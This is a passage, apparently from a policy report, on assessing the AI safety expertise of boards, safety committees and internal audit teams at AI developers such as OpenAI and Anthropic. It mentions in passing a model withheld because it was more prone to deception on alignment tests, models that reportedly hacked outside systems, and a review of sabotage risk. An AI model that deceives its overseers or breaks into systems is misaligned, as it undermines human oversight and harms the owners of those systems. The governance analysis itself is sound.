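A requirement written when models mostly answered questions in a chat window would have focused on harmful answers. The testing incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 called for the ability to judge whether a test environment can contain a model that acts by itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that watching in real time may not be feasible when several AI systems interact. Overseers may then need a different skill, assessing the safeguards before anyone switches the systems on.

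The members' abilities change too. According to the same paper, people who rely on AI for a task get less practice at it and can lose the expertise they need to oversee the AI. A score of 3 from two years ago may no longer be accurate, so every score should include a date.

Since new models arrive every few months, an annual review of the list could come several models too late. Six months is a more sensible maximum, with an earlier review if a model gains a new kind of ability, something goes wrong that the list does not cover, or a member leaves. Some parts of the list, such as understanding what 300 clean trials show, will barely change. Frequent reviews also give a company more chances to lower the standard until its current members meet it. The company should therefore keep every old version, record the reasons for each change, and have someone other than the members approve the new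 version.

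## Assessing a board or its safety committee

Once a company has written down what its safety committee must be able to do, an assessor can compare that list with the members' abilities. How thorough the comparison can be depends on the assessor's access. A consultant working for the board can read private papers and question the directors, whereas a shareholder or journalist has to rely mostly on biographies. It makes sense to start with the public evidence, which is easy to get, and then ask for the private evidence.

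### From biographies to decisions

Listed American companies publish a short biography of each director in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Many add a table with a tick for each skill the company thinks a director has. The company chooses both the skills and the threshold, so a tick for "technology" could mean that a director has trained neural networks or only that they have run a business that uses technology. A tick should therefore count as evidence of a skill only if the company gives a fact to support it.

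For each claim of AI experience, the assessor can use the director's work history to find out what they personally did, where, and when. Suppose three directors are all listed as having AI experience. One published research on testing language models, another ran a retailer that bought a chatbot, and the third sits on another board that discusses AI twice a year. Only the researcher has shown any ability to judge a model test, although the director who ran the retailer may know more about how staff misuse software. Dates matter because the field changes. Someone who left machine learning in 2015, for example, left before the architecture behind today's language models was invented.

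An interview tests whether a director still has the skills their biography suggests. General questions invite rehearsed answers, so it is better to give the director the test report from the company's last release, allow half an hour for reading, and then ask what the testers failed to try and what result would have changed the director's vote. Interviewers should ask each member the same questions separately, and at least one interviewer should know the subject well enough to recognise a confident wrong answer. Fluent directors will still seem more competent than they are, and an interview does not test how a director judges evidence while the chief executive is waiting for approval.

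Agendas and minutes show how the members work together. An assessor can extract from them:

- how many hours a year the committee spends on AI safety, and how much of that goes on presentations;
- how many days before a meeting the papers arrive, and whether they include outside assessors' full reports or only management's summary;
- who asks questions, and about what;
- whether safety staff ever meet the committee without their managers;
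- what the committee asked for, and whether it got it.

Lawyers often keep board minutes short with future lawsuits in mind, so a missing argument proves little, but it is more serious if the minutes omit a whole subject. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders used Delaware law to obtain the board's records. In 2021 a Delaware court let their lawsuit go ahead, partly because the records suggested that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had not discussed it regularly. The directors settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The directors' biographies would have given an outsider little warning, because the board had included former chief executives and senior government officials.

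Past decisions are the best evidence of performance. The sample should include decisions that turned out well, since a sample of only failures would make any committee look bad. For each decision, the assessor checks what the members knew at the time, whether they asked for missing evidence, and whether managers did what the committee told them. A committee that approved 12 releases out of 12 may still review proposals carefully, because managers who expect a refusal will hold back a weak proposal. But 12 approvals with no conditions, delays or requests for more tests would be hard to reconcile with careful review.

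### Why the public counts disagree

Several organisations have counted AI expertise on American boards, and their figures range from under 3% to over 50%. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, covers 3,048 companies. Of these, 245 disclosed board-level oversight of AI and 481 disclosed at least one director with AI skills. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, written for ISS's competitor Glass Lewis, covers only the S&P 100, a group of very large companies. Henderson and Smith's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), written for the accounting firm EY, counts AI experience in the S&P 500. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported its figure as a share of individual directors.

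| Count | Companies covered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | Companies that disclose board oversight of AI | 8% |
| ISS | The same | Companies that disclose a director with AI skills | 16% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | Companies that disclose board oversight of AI | 54% |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500 | Companies that cite AI experience for at least one director | 37% |
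| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500 | Directors with cited AI experience | 5% |
| Conference Board | US companies | Directors with AI expertise | 2.7% |

Most of these figures are consistent with each other. The 8% and the 54% both measure disclosed oversight, but the ISS sample includes thousands of smaller companies. The 37% is a share of companies, and the 5% is a share of directors on the same boards. An average S&P 500 board has about 11 members, so 5% of directors is about 0.55 per company. If all of these directors sit on the boards of 37% of the companies, each of those boards has about 1.5 of them. The Conference Board's 2.7% is comparable to the 5% because both are shares of directors. They may differ because they cover different years or companies, or define expertise differently.

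Oversight is also separate from skill. At least 236 companies have a skilled director but have not disclosed oversight to ISS's satisfaction, so those directors may have no formal oversight role.

All these figures measure what companies disclose. The share of S&P 500 companies citing directors' AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Henderson and Smith present this as companies responding to investors by highlighting directors' relevant experience, so some of the rise could come from rewritten biographies of existing directors. Counts of experts can also miss real effort, such as training directors in AI. Wenger found that Lockheed Martin identified directors with AI expertise in its skills table, while Citigroup identified none but trained its directors in AI.

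### Three ways to require expertise

Regulators have tried to improve boards' expertise before. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 directed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed companies disclose whether their audit committee has at least one "financial expert", and to explain why if it has none. The company names the expert and states whether they are independent of management. Under the SEC's definition, the expert:

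- understands accounting principles and financial statements;
- can assess how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- has prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated accounts about as complex as the company's own, or actively supervised people who did;
- understands internal controls over financial reporting;
- understands what an audit committee does.

The third item in the SEC's definition of a financial expert would be the most useful to copy for AI. Requiring experience with systems as complex as the company's own would distinguish someone who has tested frontier models from someone who once oversaw a spam filter. The SEC stated that being named a financial expert does not increase a person's legal liability, which made the role easier to fill. Its first proposal focused on accounting experience. After companies objected that too few people would qualify, the SEC widened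 the definition to include, for instance, a chief executive who had supervised a finance chief.

The SEC proposed something similar for cybersecurity in March 2022. Companies would have had to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. The proposal set no minimum level of expertise, but suggested considering work experience, degrees and certificates. The SEC dropped the requirement in July 2023 because it had come to accept that managers do most cybersecurity work, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy can often oversee them without being specialists. The final rule instead requires companies to describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

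That reasoning is sensible for a supermarket chain that buys its AI from another company, but it is much weaker for a frontier developer, because the danger comes from the product itself and the managers who understand it best also gain from releasing it.

Under both SEC approaches the company judges its own directors, whereas in banking the supervisor judges them. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, examines each director's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the board is suitable as a whole. It normally interviews new chief executives and chairs at the top of a banking group, and can interview others if it still has doubts after reviewing the paperwork. It can reject a candidate or approve one on condition that they take training.

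An interview with a supervisor does not guarantee that a board member is competent. In 2010 Britain's Financial Services Authority interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, and approved him as chair of the Co-operative Bank. One of the interviewers later said that the bank had needed someone to manage an unwieldy board, and that the authority had asked for deputy chairs who knew banking. In 2013 the bank revealed a £1.5 billion capital shortfall. When a parliamentary committee then asked Flowers for the bank's total assets, he said about £3 billion, but the correct figure was £47 billion. The authority had judged the board's competence collectively, expecting the deputies to make up for the chair, and had not insisted on a minimum level of knowledge for the chair himself.

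### Whether expert directors help

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. They measured how far each company's share price departed from its expected path over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when the new member was an expert in accounting, but did not react when the member had broader financial experience, such as running a company. The gains were concentrated in companies whose governance was already fairly strong.

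This supports a narrow definition of expertise and suggests that an expert is worth more on a board that is willing to listen. But share prices reflect what investors expected, and investors could have been wrong about what the experts would do.

Krishnan (2005), in *Audit Committee Quality and Internal Control*, came closer to measuring oversight itself. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that changed auditors had to disclose problems with their internal controls. Krishnan found that such problems were less common where the audit committee was independent and had financial expertise. The comparison cannot show that these committees prevented problems, because well-run companies may attract better directors.

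Banks provide the strongest contrary evidence. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared American bank holding companies before and during the financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse during it. The researchers considered whether powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, and found that this did not explain the result. The experts apparently understood the risks and supported taking them because they looked profitable for shareholders at the time.

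By contrast, Hau and Thum's *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009) found that German banks whose supervisory boards had less financial competence tended to have larger losses in the crisis. The study examined the backgrounds of 593 board members at the country's 29 largest banks. State-owned banks had the less experienced boards, so something else about state ownership may have contributed to the losses.

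The two bank studies are compatible if a lack of expertise is dangerous but directors use the expertise they have to pursue whatever goals they hold. A director who understands frontier models could use that understanding to stop a bad release or to argue for a faster one. An assessor therefore has to look at directors' shareholdings, pay and voting records as well as their expertise. AI safety committees are still too few and too new for a comparable study, so all of this evidence is drawn by analogy from banks.

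### Whether to designate an AI expert

A rule modelled on the financial expert disclosure requirement would cost little and would reveal which companies have no expert to name. Staff and outside assessors would also know whom to approach with a technical concern. Companies without an expert could explain why, so the rule would not force them to appoint a poor candidate.

The main danger of having a single AI expert on a board is that the other directors can leave the hard questions to that person. ISS calls this the "lone expert" problem. In the five sectors where AI skills are most common, ISS found only 128 companies with two or more AI-skilled directors. Good candidates are also scarce, and many work for AI companies or own shares in them. Henderson and Smith add that technology changes so fast that boards also need continuing education and independent outside advice.

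These arguments give good reason not to rely on one expert, but little reason to oppose disclosure. A better rule would require a frontier developer to name the members qualified in each critical ability, state the evidence for their qualifications, and explain why any ability has fewer than two qualified members. A company that only uses AI could reasonably do with less, such as one director who can follow a technical report, with training for the others.

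### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has published more about its safety committee than most of its rivals have. OpenAI (2024) announced that the board had formed the committee in May 2024 with four members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee that September. By then, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, had joined and brought experience in cybersecurity. Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and researches AI safety and the robustness of models, had also joined and now chairs the committee.

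Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His appointment was valuable by the standard of the committee table in the previous section, because the committee now has two members who can plainly judge model tests. However, those two members, Nakasone and the original four all lack a background in biology.

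The appointment also shows why an assessor should check the details of a role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says he has a seat on its own board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation but also covers the company, so he can still influence the company's safety decisions.

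Christiano's independence is harder to judge. He is a former employee, and an assessor would check for financial ties from that time. On the other hand, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, while stressing that the numbers were subjective. He also stated that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

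He kept his job as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, but the OpenAI Foundation noted that he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but it also means that one of the few people qualified to oversee frontier AI now checks one company instead of several.

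The committee has substantial formal power. OpenAI's safety framework lets it review management's decisions and demand reports, and allows the board to reverse a decision. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model.

Two of OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 would be good ones to review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards. At the end of the month, it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News'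 *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

Withholding a model is costly, so the second decision is good evidence about OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the committee, because Jain works for management. The committee might have insisted on the delay, agreed to it or merely heard about it. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings months before its models hacked outside systems, and an assessor would also want to know whether those warnings reached the committee. Сизов reported that, as of 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents and OpenAI had not answered a question from the news site TechCrunch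 about his view of them.

### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

In addition to its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the Trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. It describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

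Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust is meant to give the company's directors a reason to take the public interest seriously. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may balance the public interest against profit, but that legal form does not make them answerable to the public.

Choosing directors is a different task from judging a model, and a trustee can be good at it without being a scientist. But then the directors have to know the science. The published biographies of the outside directors are strong in other things:

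| Director | Background |
|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; former director of Facebook and Microsoft |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former deputy White House chief of staff |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician-scientist and chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor |

Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is similar to deciding whether a risky product is ready. He may also be able to judge claims about biological risk. Hastings studied computer science in the 1980s and has given $50 million to Bowdoin College for work on AI, which shows interest in the subject but not an ability to judge a safety test. None of the four is known for research on AI safety. Jay Kreps, a software engineer who founded the data company Confluent, left the board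 in May 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has the technical knowledge but cannot act as a check on his own decisions.

The Trust has moved in the same direction. Christiano was one of its first trustees and left in 2024 for his government job. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law, governance and international affairs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

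The Trust's power is also disputed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older forum post, pointed out that the Trust's legal terms could easily leave it weak in practice, even if nobody intended that. The 2026 filing settles part of this by spelling out the Trust's control over a majority of board seats. But it also gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

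The independent committee that Anthropic has to set up under the White House Accord will be a better test of competence than the board's membership, because the committee's members will be the ones reading the safety reports.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers disclose less that an assessor can use. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has included John Hennessy, an eminent computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize for engineering enzymes. Few boards could match their expertise in computing and biology. But the current version of Google DeepMind's safety framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", where the previous version named three internal councils, so a reader cannot tell whether Hennessy or Arnold has any part in decisions about models.

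Meta assigns oversight of AI to its board's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, which also oversees content and the well-being of young people. Wenger found that Meta's 2025 proxy statement disclosed neither directors' skills nor any continuing education for them. Several shareholder proposals about AI won high support from investors unaffiliated with the company, but Meta's founder can defeat such proposals because he holds shares with extra votes.

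xAI's framework gives no structured way for reports on risk to reach senior management or the board. With no named committee, there are no members to assess. An outsider should record that as a gap and not try to fill it with Elon Musk's reputation, good or bad.

### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of these companies. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will identify and limit severe risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

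Each criterion gets a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria have different weights, but their four groups count equally. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
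|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
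| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion. It would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow board committees, risk officers and internal audit from banks and airlines but mostly have not. In risk analysis even the imaginary company gets only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

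None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to find previously unknown kinds of risk. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The governance scores for the five leading developers show what each has promised about oversight:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
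|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People who challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

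Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on external audit, with 90% for promising annual audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures work. Companies did best on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Executives usually make the final decision.

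Stelling and colleagues also compared versions of the policies over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed many uses of "would" to "may". Google DeepMind's revision removed the names of its councils and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Neither company clearly justified the changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and published long explanations, but the scoring covers its older policy.

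The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure promises, which companies do not always keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document it had committed to. A company with good private practices but a thin policy will score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The ranking depends on what is measured. The website AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Meta is slightly ahead in this ranking.

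The criteria cover whether a committee exists and what it may do, but not who is on it, which is their biggest limitation for judging a board's competence. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got the same 90% as OpenAI because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. It would have received the same score even if its directors knew nothing about AI. The researchers make a similar point about audits, noting that a company can score well and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise.

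### What outsiders cannot learn

A careful outsider can establish roughly who sits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards, what they did before, and some of their formal powers. This is enough to spot skills a board lacks, but not to tell whether members read the full test results or a ten-page summary, how long they had, who disagreed, or what managers did with their requests. Outsiders also cannot interview the directors. They may therefore be unable to distinguish a committee that has quietly stopped dangerous releases from one that has never asked a difficult question.

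An outsider's assessment should therefore leave those entries as "unknown". Scoring them as zero would penalize a company for confidentiality that may be justified, and giving them an average score would reward it for disclosing nothing. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's minutes and board papers if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating credible signs of wrongdoing. This law covers Anthropic, a Delaware company that is about to gain many more shareholders.

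## Assessing an internal audit function

A board committee relies on the reports it receives, and internal auditors are supposed to check those reports against the facts. They work inside the company all year, so they can learn things that an outside assessor would miss on a short visit. But the public rarely sees their findings, so assessing the auditors falls mostly to the board or someone it hires.

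### What internal audit would check

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audit work into three levels: the model, the systems around it, and the governance of both. The paper is written for frontier developers, but the levels also suit a company that uses AI but doesn't develop it, such as a bank that buys a model to score loan applications.

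| Level | At a frontier developer | At the bank | What the auditor must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities show what the model can really do? | Does the model score applicants accurately and fairly? | Model evaluation, statistics |
| System | Who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)? Would monitoring catch misuse? | Would staff notice if the scores became less accurate? | Security, access controls, logs |
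| Governance | Do the right people decide on releases, with the right information? | Who approved the model, and who can switch it off? | Decision-making, risk management |

Audits of the model cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Audits of governance are the cheapest, and ordinary auditors can do them with interviews and documents. A company could therefore be tempted to audit governance and little else. Gomez and colleagues warn against this with the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, so it could easily have passed an audit of governance alone, but it had not fixed a known flaw in its software.

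Suppose a developer has a rule that two people must approve any copy of a model's weights. The auditor could use four kinds of evidence to check it:

1. Policies and organisation charts show that the rule exists and who is responsible for it.
2. System documentation shows whether the software is designed to demand two approvals.
3. Interviews and incident records show whether staff approve each other's requests without reading them.
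4. Access logs show whether every copy in the past six months had two approvals.

If the log lists 40 copies of the weights, all with two approvals, an auditor who knows little about security would probably report that the two-approval rule works. A better auditor would ask whether an administrator can copy the weights without using the approval tool, since the log would miss such a copy. They would then compare the log with a separate record, such as network traffic.

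The technical evidence is also the most sensitive, since a leak of the weights could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors see such material in monitored, time-limited sessions. OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research similar access to study the written reasoning of two of its models. If a company refuses even this access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

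### What the profession's standards require

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which cover the whole profession, allow auditors to take on only work for which they "have or can attain" the necessary skills. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, must make sure that the team collectively has the skills for all the services it offers, or obtain any that are missing.

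The standards also require internal auditors to report when they lack the necessary skills. When planning an audit, they must work out what staff, money and technology it needs, and tell the head of internal audit if they do not have enough. The head must tell the board how any shortage affects the work. If the annual plan leaves out an audit of a high-risk area, the head must explain why.

An internal audit team that lacks the skills to audit a model can train its staff, hire someone, contract an outside specialist, borrow a "guest auditor" from elsewhere in the company, or rely on another assessor's work after checking that it is sound. If none of these is possible, it can tell the board that nobody will audit the model this year. It would be dishonest to check a few policies and call the result an AI audit.

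"Can attain" is loose enough that a team could satisfy it by promising to learn model evaluation during the audit. An assessor should ask what training the auditors will take, when they will finish it, and who will supervise them until then.

The Institute's suggested competencies include information technology, data analysis and emerging issues, but they do not single out AI. Each company has to decide what its AI auditors need to know. The simplest way is to go through the annual plan and compare each audit with the team's abilities, as in this invented example:

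| Planned audit | Ability needed | Auditors who have it | What the head of audit should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release approvals | Governance | 4 | Go ahead |
| Access to model weights | Security | 1 | Go ahead, but have an outside specialist review the work |
| Tests for biological risk | Model evaluation, biology | 0 | Hire specialists, or tell the board that the audit will not happen |

A team that never reports a gap like the one in the bottom row is either unusually well staffed or not looking.

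### In-house staff, hired specialists or both

The companies that signed the White House Accord have to decide who will staff their internal checking teams. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | They know the company, can follow up on fixes for years, and keep secrets inside it | Outsiders may not trust them, and few people know both auditing and AI |
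| An outside firm | It can start quickly, knows how to run audits, and has seen other companies | It knows less about the company's systems, needs access to its secrets, and may also want to sell it advice |
| A mix, led by an in-house head of audit | Employees supply knowledge of the company, and specialists supply missing skills | The two groups can duplicate work or each leave a problem to the other |

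They favour the mix because it is the most flexible. The in-house auditors can handle the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked in a similar way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and saw little of the underlying sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but it makes the specialists' conclusions depend on the quality of the answers they get.

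A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mix of outsourced and in-house work, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

Gomez and colleagues rate an outside firm as more likely to be independent than an in-house team. That seems too generous if managers choose and pay the firm, as the Gujarat experiment showed. An employee whom only the board can dismiss may well be freer to criticise management than a consultant who hopes for another contract. The board should choose any outside firm itself.

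The head of internal audit answers to the board and usually also to an executive for day-to-day matters such as expenses. Kahl (2025), in *External Quality Assessment Successful Practices and Enhancement Observations*, recommends that this executive be the chief executive rather than someone who runs an area that internal audit checks. At a frontier developer, the head of research would be an especially bad choice.

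The best technical candidates for an in-house team are often the engineers who built the controls. Under the Institute's standards, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if they audit something they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but AI systems change quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so after a year's wait, the system an engineer knew may be three models old. It would often be quicker to recruit an engineer with the same skills from a team that did not build the control.

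Developers release models too often for an annual audit of a model's safeguards to keep up. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest technical controls, and automated checks where possible. They also describe rapid reviews, which give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Auditors can finish a rapid review between two releases, but frequent reviews take up the time of the safety staff whose work they are checking.

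This proposal is based on practice in banking and other industries, and nobody has yet shown that it makes frontier AI safer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one reason to try it. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who does the assessment. By 2025, few developers had promised internal audit, judging by their safety frameworks.

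### How many internal auditors can audit AI

*Focus on the Future* (Chambers, 2026) reports that only 28% of 213 internal audit leaders in North America and Europe were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Optro, which sells audit software, commissioned the survey in 2025, and the respondents volunteered from a panel of its customers. The figure could be too high, because companies that buy such software may be more comfortable with technology than most. But Optro has a commercial interest in showing that auditors need help with AI.

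Confidence is a poor measure of skill. A team that has tried to test a model may be more competent than one that never has, but less confident because it knows how hard testing is. The survey also covered few organisations that build AI, since technology companies of all kinds made up only 12% of the sample. Its more useful finding may be that 63% of the organisations had not defined how much AI risk they would accept or how they would govern AI. Without such rules to check against, even a skilled auditor struggles to assess a company's use of AI.

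Other surveys cover related subjects rather than the ability to audit AI. *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, a report by the Internal Audit Foundation and Optro, concerns criminals who use AI, for instance to forge an invoice or imitate a manager's voice. An auditor who is good at spotting forged invoices may not know how to test a loan-scoring model. The report also covers how auditors use AI in their own work. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities*, 35% of audit functions use AI extensively for planning and 19% for fieldwork, and 83% of leaders expect to use it more in the coming year. Using a chatbot to draft an audit plan takes far less knowledge than auditing the chatbot. If a head of internal audit tells the board that the team is "ready for AI", the board should ask whether that means detecting AI-enabled fraud,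 using AI in audits or auditing AI systems.

Money limits what even a skilled team can do. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), for which Optro was again a partner, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding mostly or completely sufficient | 53% | 45% |
| Funding not sufficient | 22% | 30% |
| Budget cut in the past year | 11% | 19% |

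Banks and other financial firms did much better than the rest, with 40% reporting a bigger budget and 9% a cut. In health care, a third reported cuts, though only 30 organisations answered. A hospital that starts using AI for diagnosis may therefore find it harder than a bank to pay for someone who can audit it. The figures also rely on the opinions of people who want larger budgets, though budget cuts are harder to exaggerate.

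### What certificates show

The profession's main qualification, the Certified Internal Auditor, covers auditing in general. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information technology, offers a more specific credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification and then take an exam of 90 multiple-choice questions. Nearly half the questions cover how organisations develop and run AI systems, about a third cover governance and risk, and the rest cover audit tools and techniques.

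Someone who passes has shown they know the vocabulary, the common risks and the usual controls. This is especially useful to an auditor at a company that buys its AI, who needs to ask the vendor sensible questions. A pass also gives a board some protection against people who simply add "AI" to their job title.

A multiple-choice exam cannot show whether an auditor would notice that a log is incomplete, because the question has to point out the log and include the right answer among the choices. It also cannot show whether the auditor can run tests on a model, judge a biologist's grading of the model's answers, or stand up to an engineer who insists that a problem is harmless. The exam tests one person, so it does not show whether the team as a whole has the skills it needs.

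Some AI training for auditors covers using AI rather than auditing it. The Institute of Internal Auditors offers a course on writing prompts and a certificate in using AI to coordinate the work of different assurance teams. The insurer MetLife runs separate workshops on using AI and on auditing it. In the auditing workshops, auditors take one of the company's real uses of AI, decide what to examine, and test its basic controls against MetLife's AI policy. This is closer to the job than an exam is, but it mainly teaches auditors to check whether staff follow the policy, and they would need other skills to judge whether the policy is adequate.

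A board that wants better evidence of an auditor's competence than a certificate can ask for the working papers from an AI audit the auditor has already done. An auditor who has done three thorough audits of AI systems but has no certificate is a safer choice than one who has only the certificate.

### How an external quality assessment works

The Institute of Internal Auditors requires internal audit functions to undergo an external quality assessment at least once every five years. The assessors must be independent and qualified, and at least one must be a Certified Internal Auditor. Staff from another department or a parent company do not count as independent. Two companies cannot assess each other's audit functions, but three or more may be able to rotate assessments among themselves. Alternatively, an internal audit function may assess itself and have a qualified outsider validate the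 result.

No one on the assessment team is required to know anything about AI. The five years allowed between assessments is also a long time in this field. An internal audit function that passed in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, does not need another assessment until January 2027.

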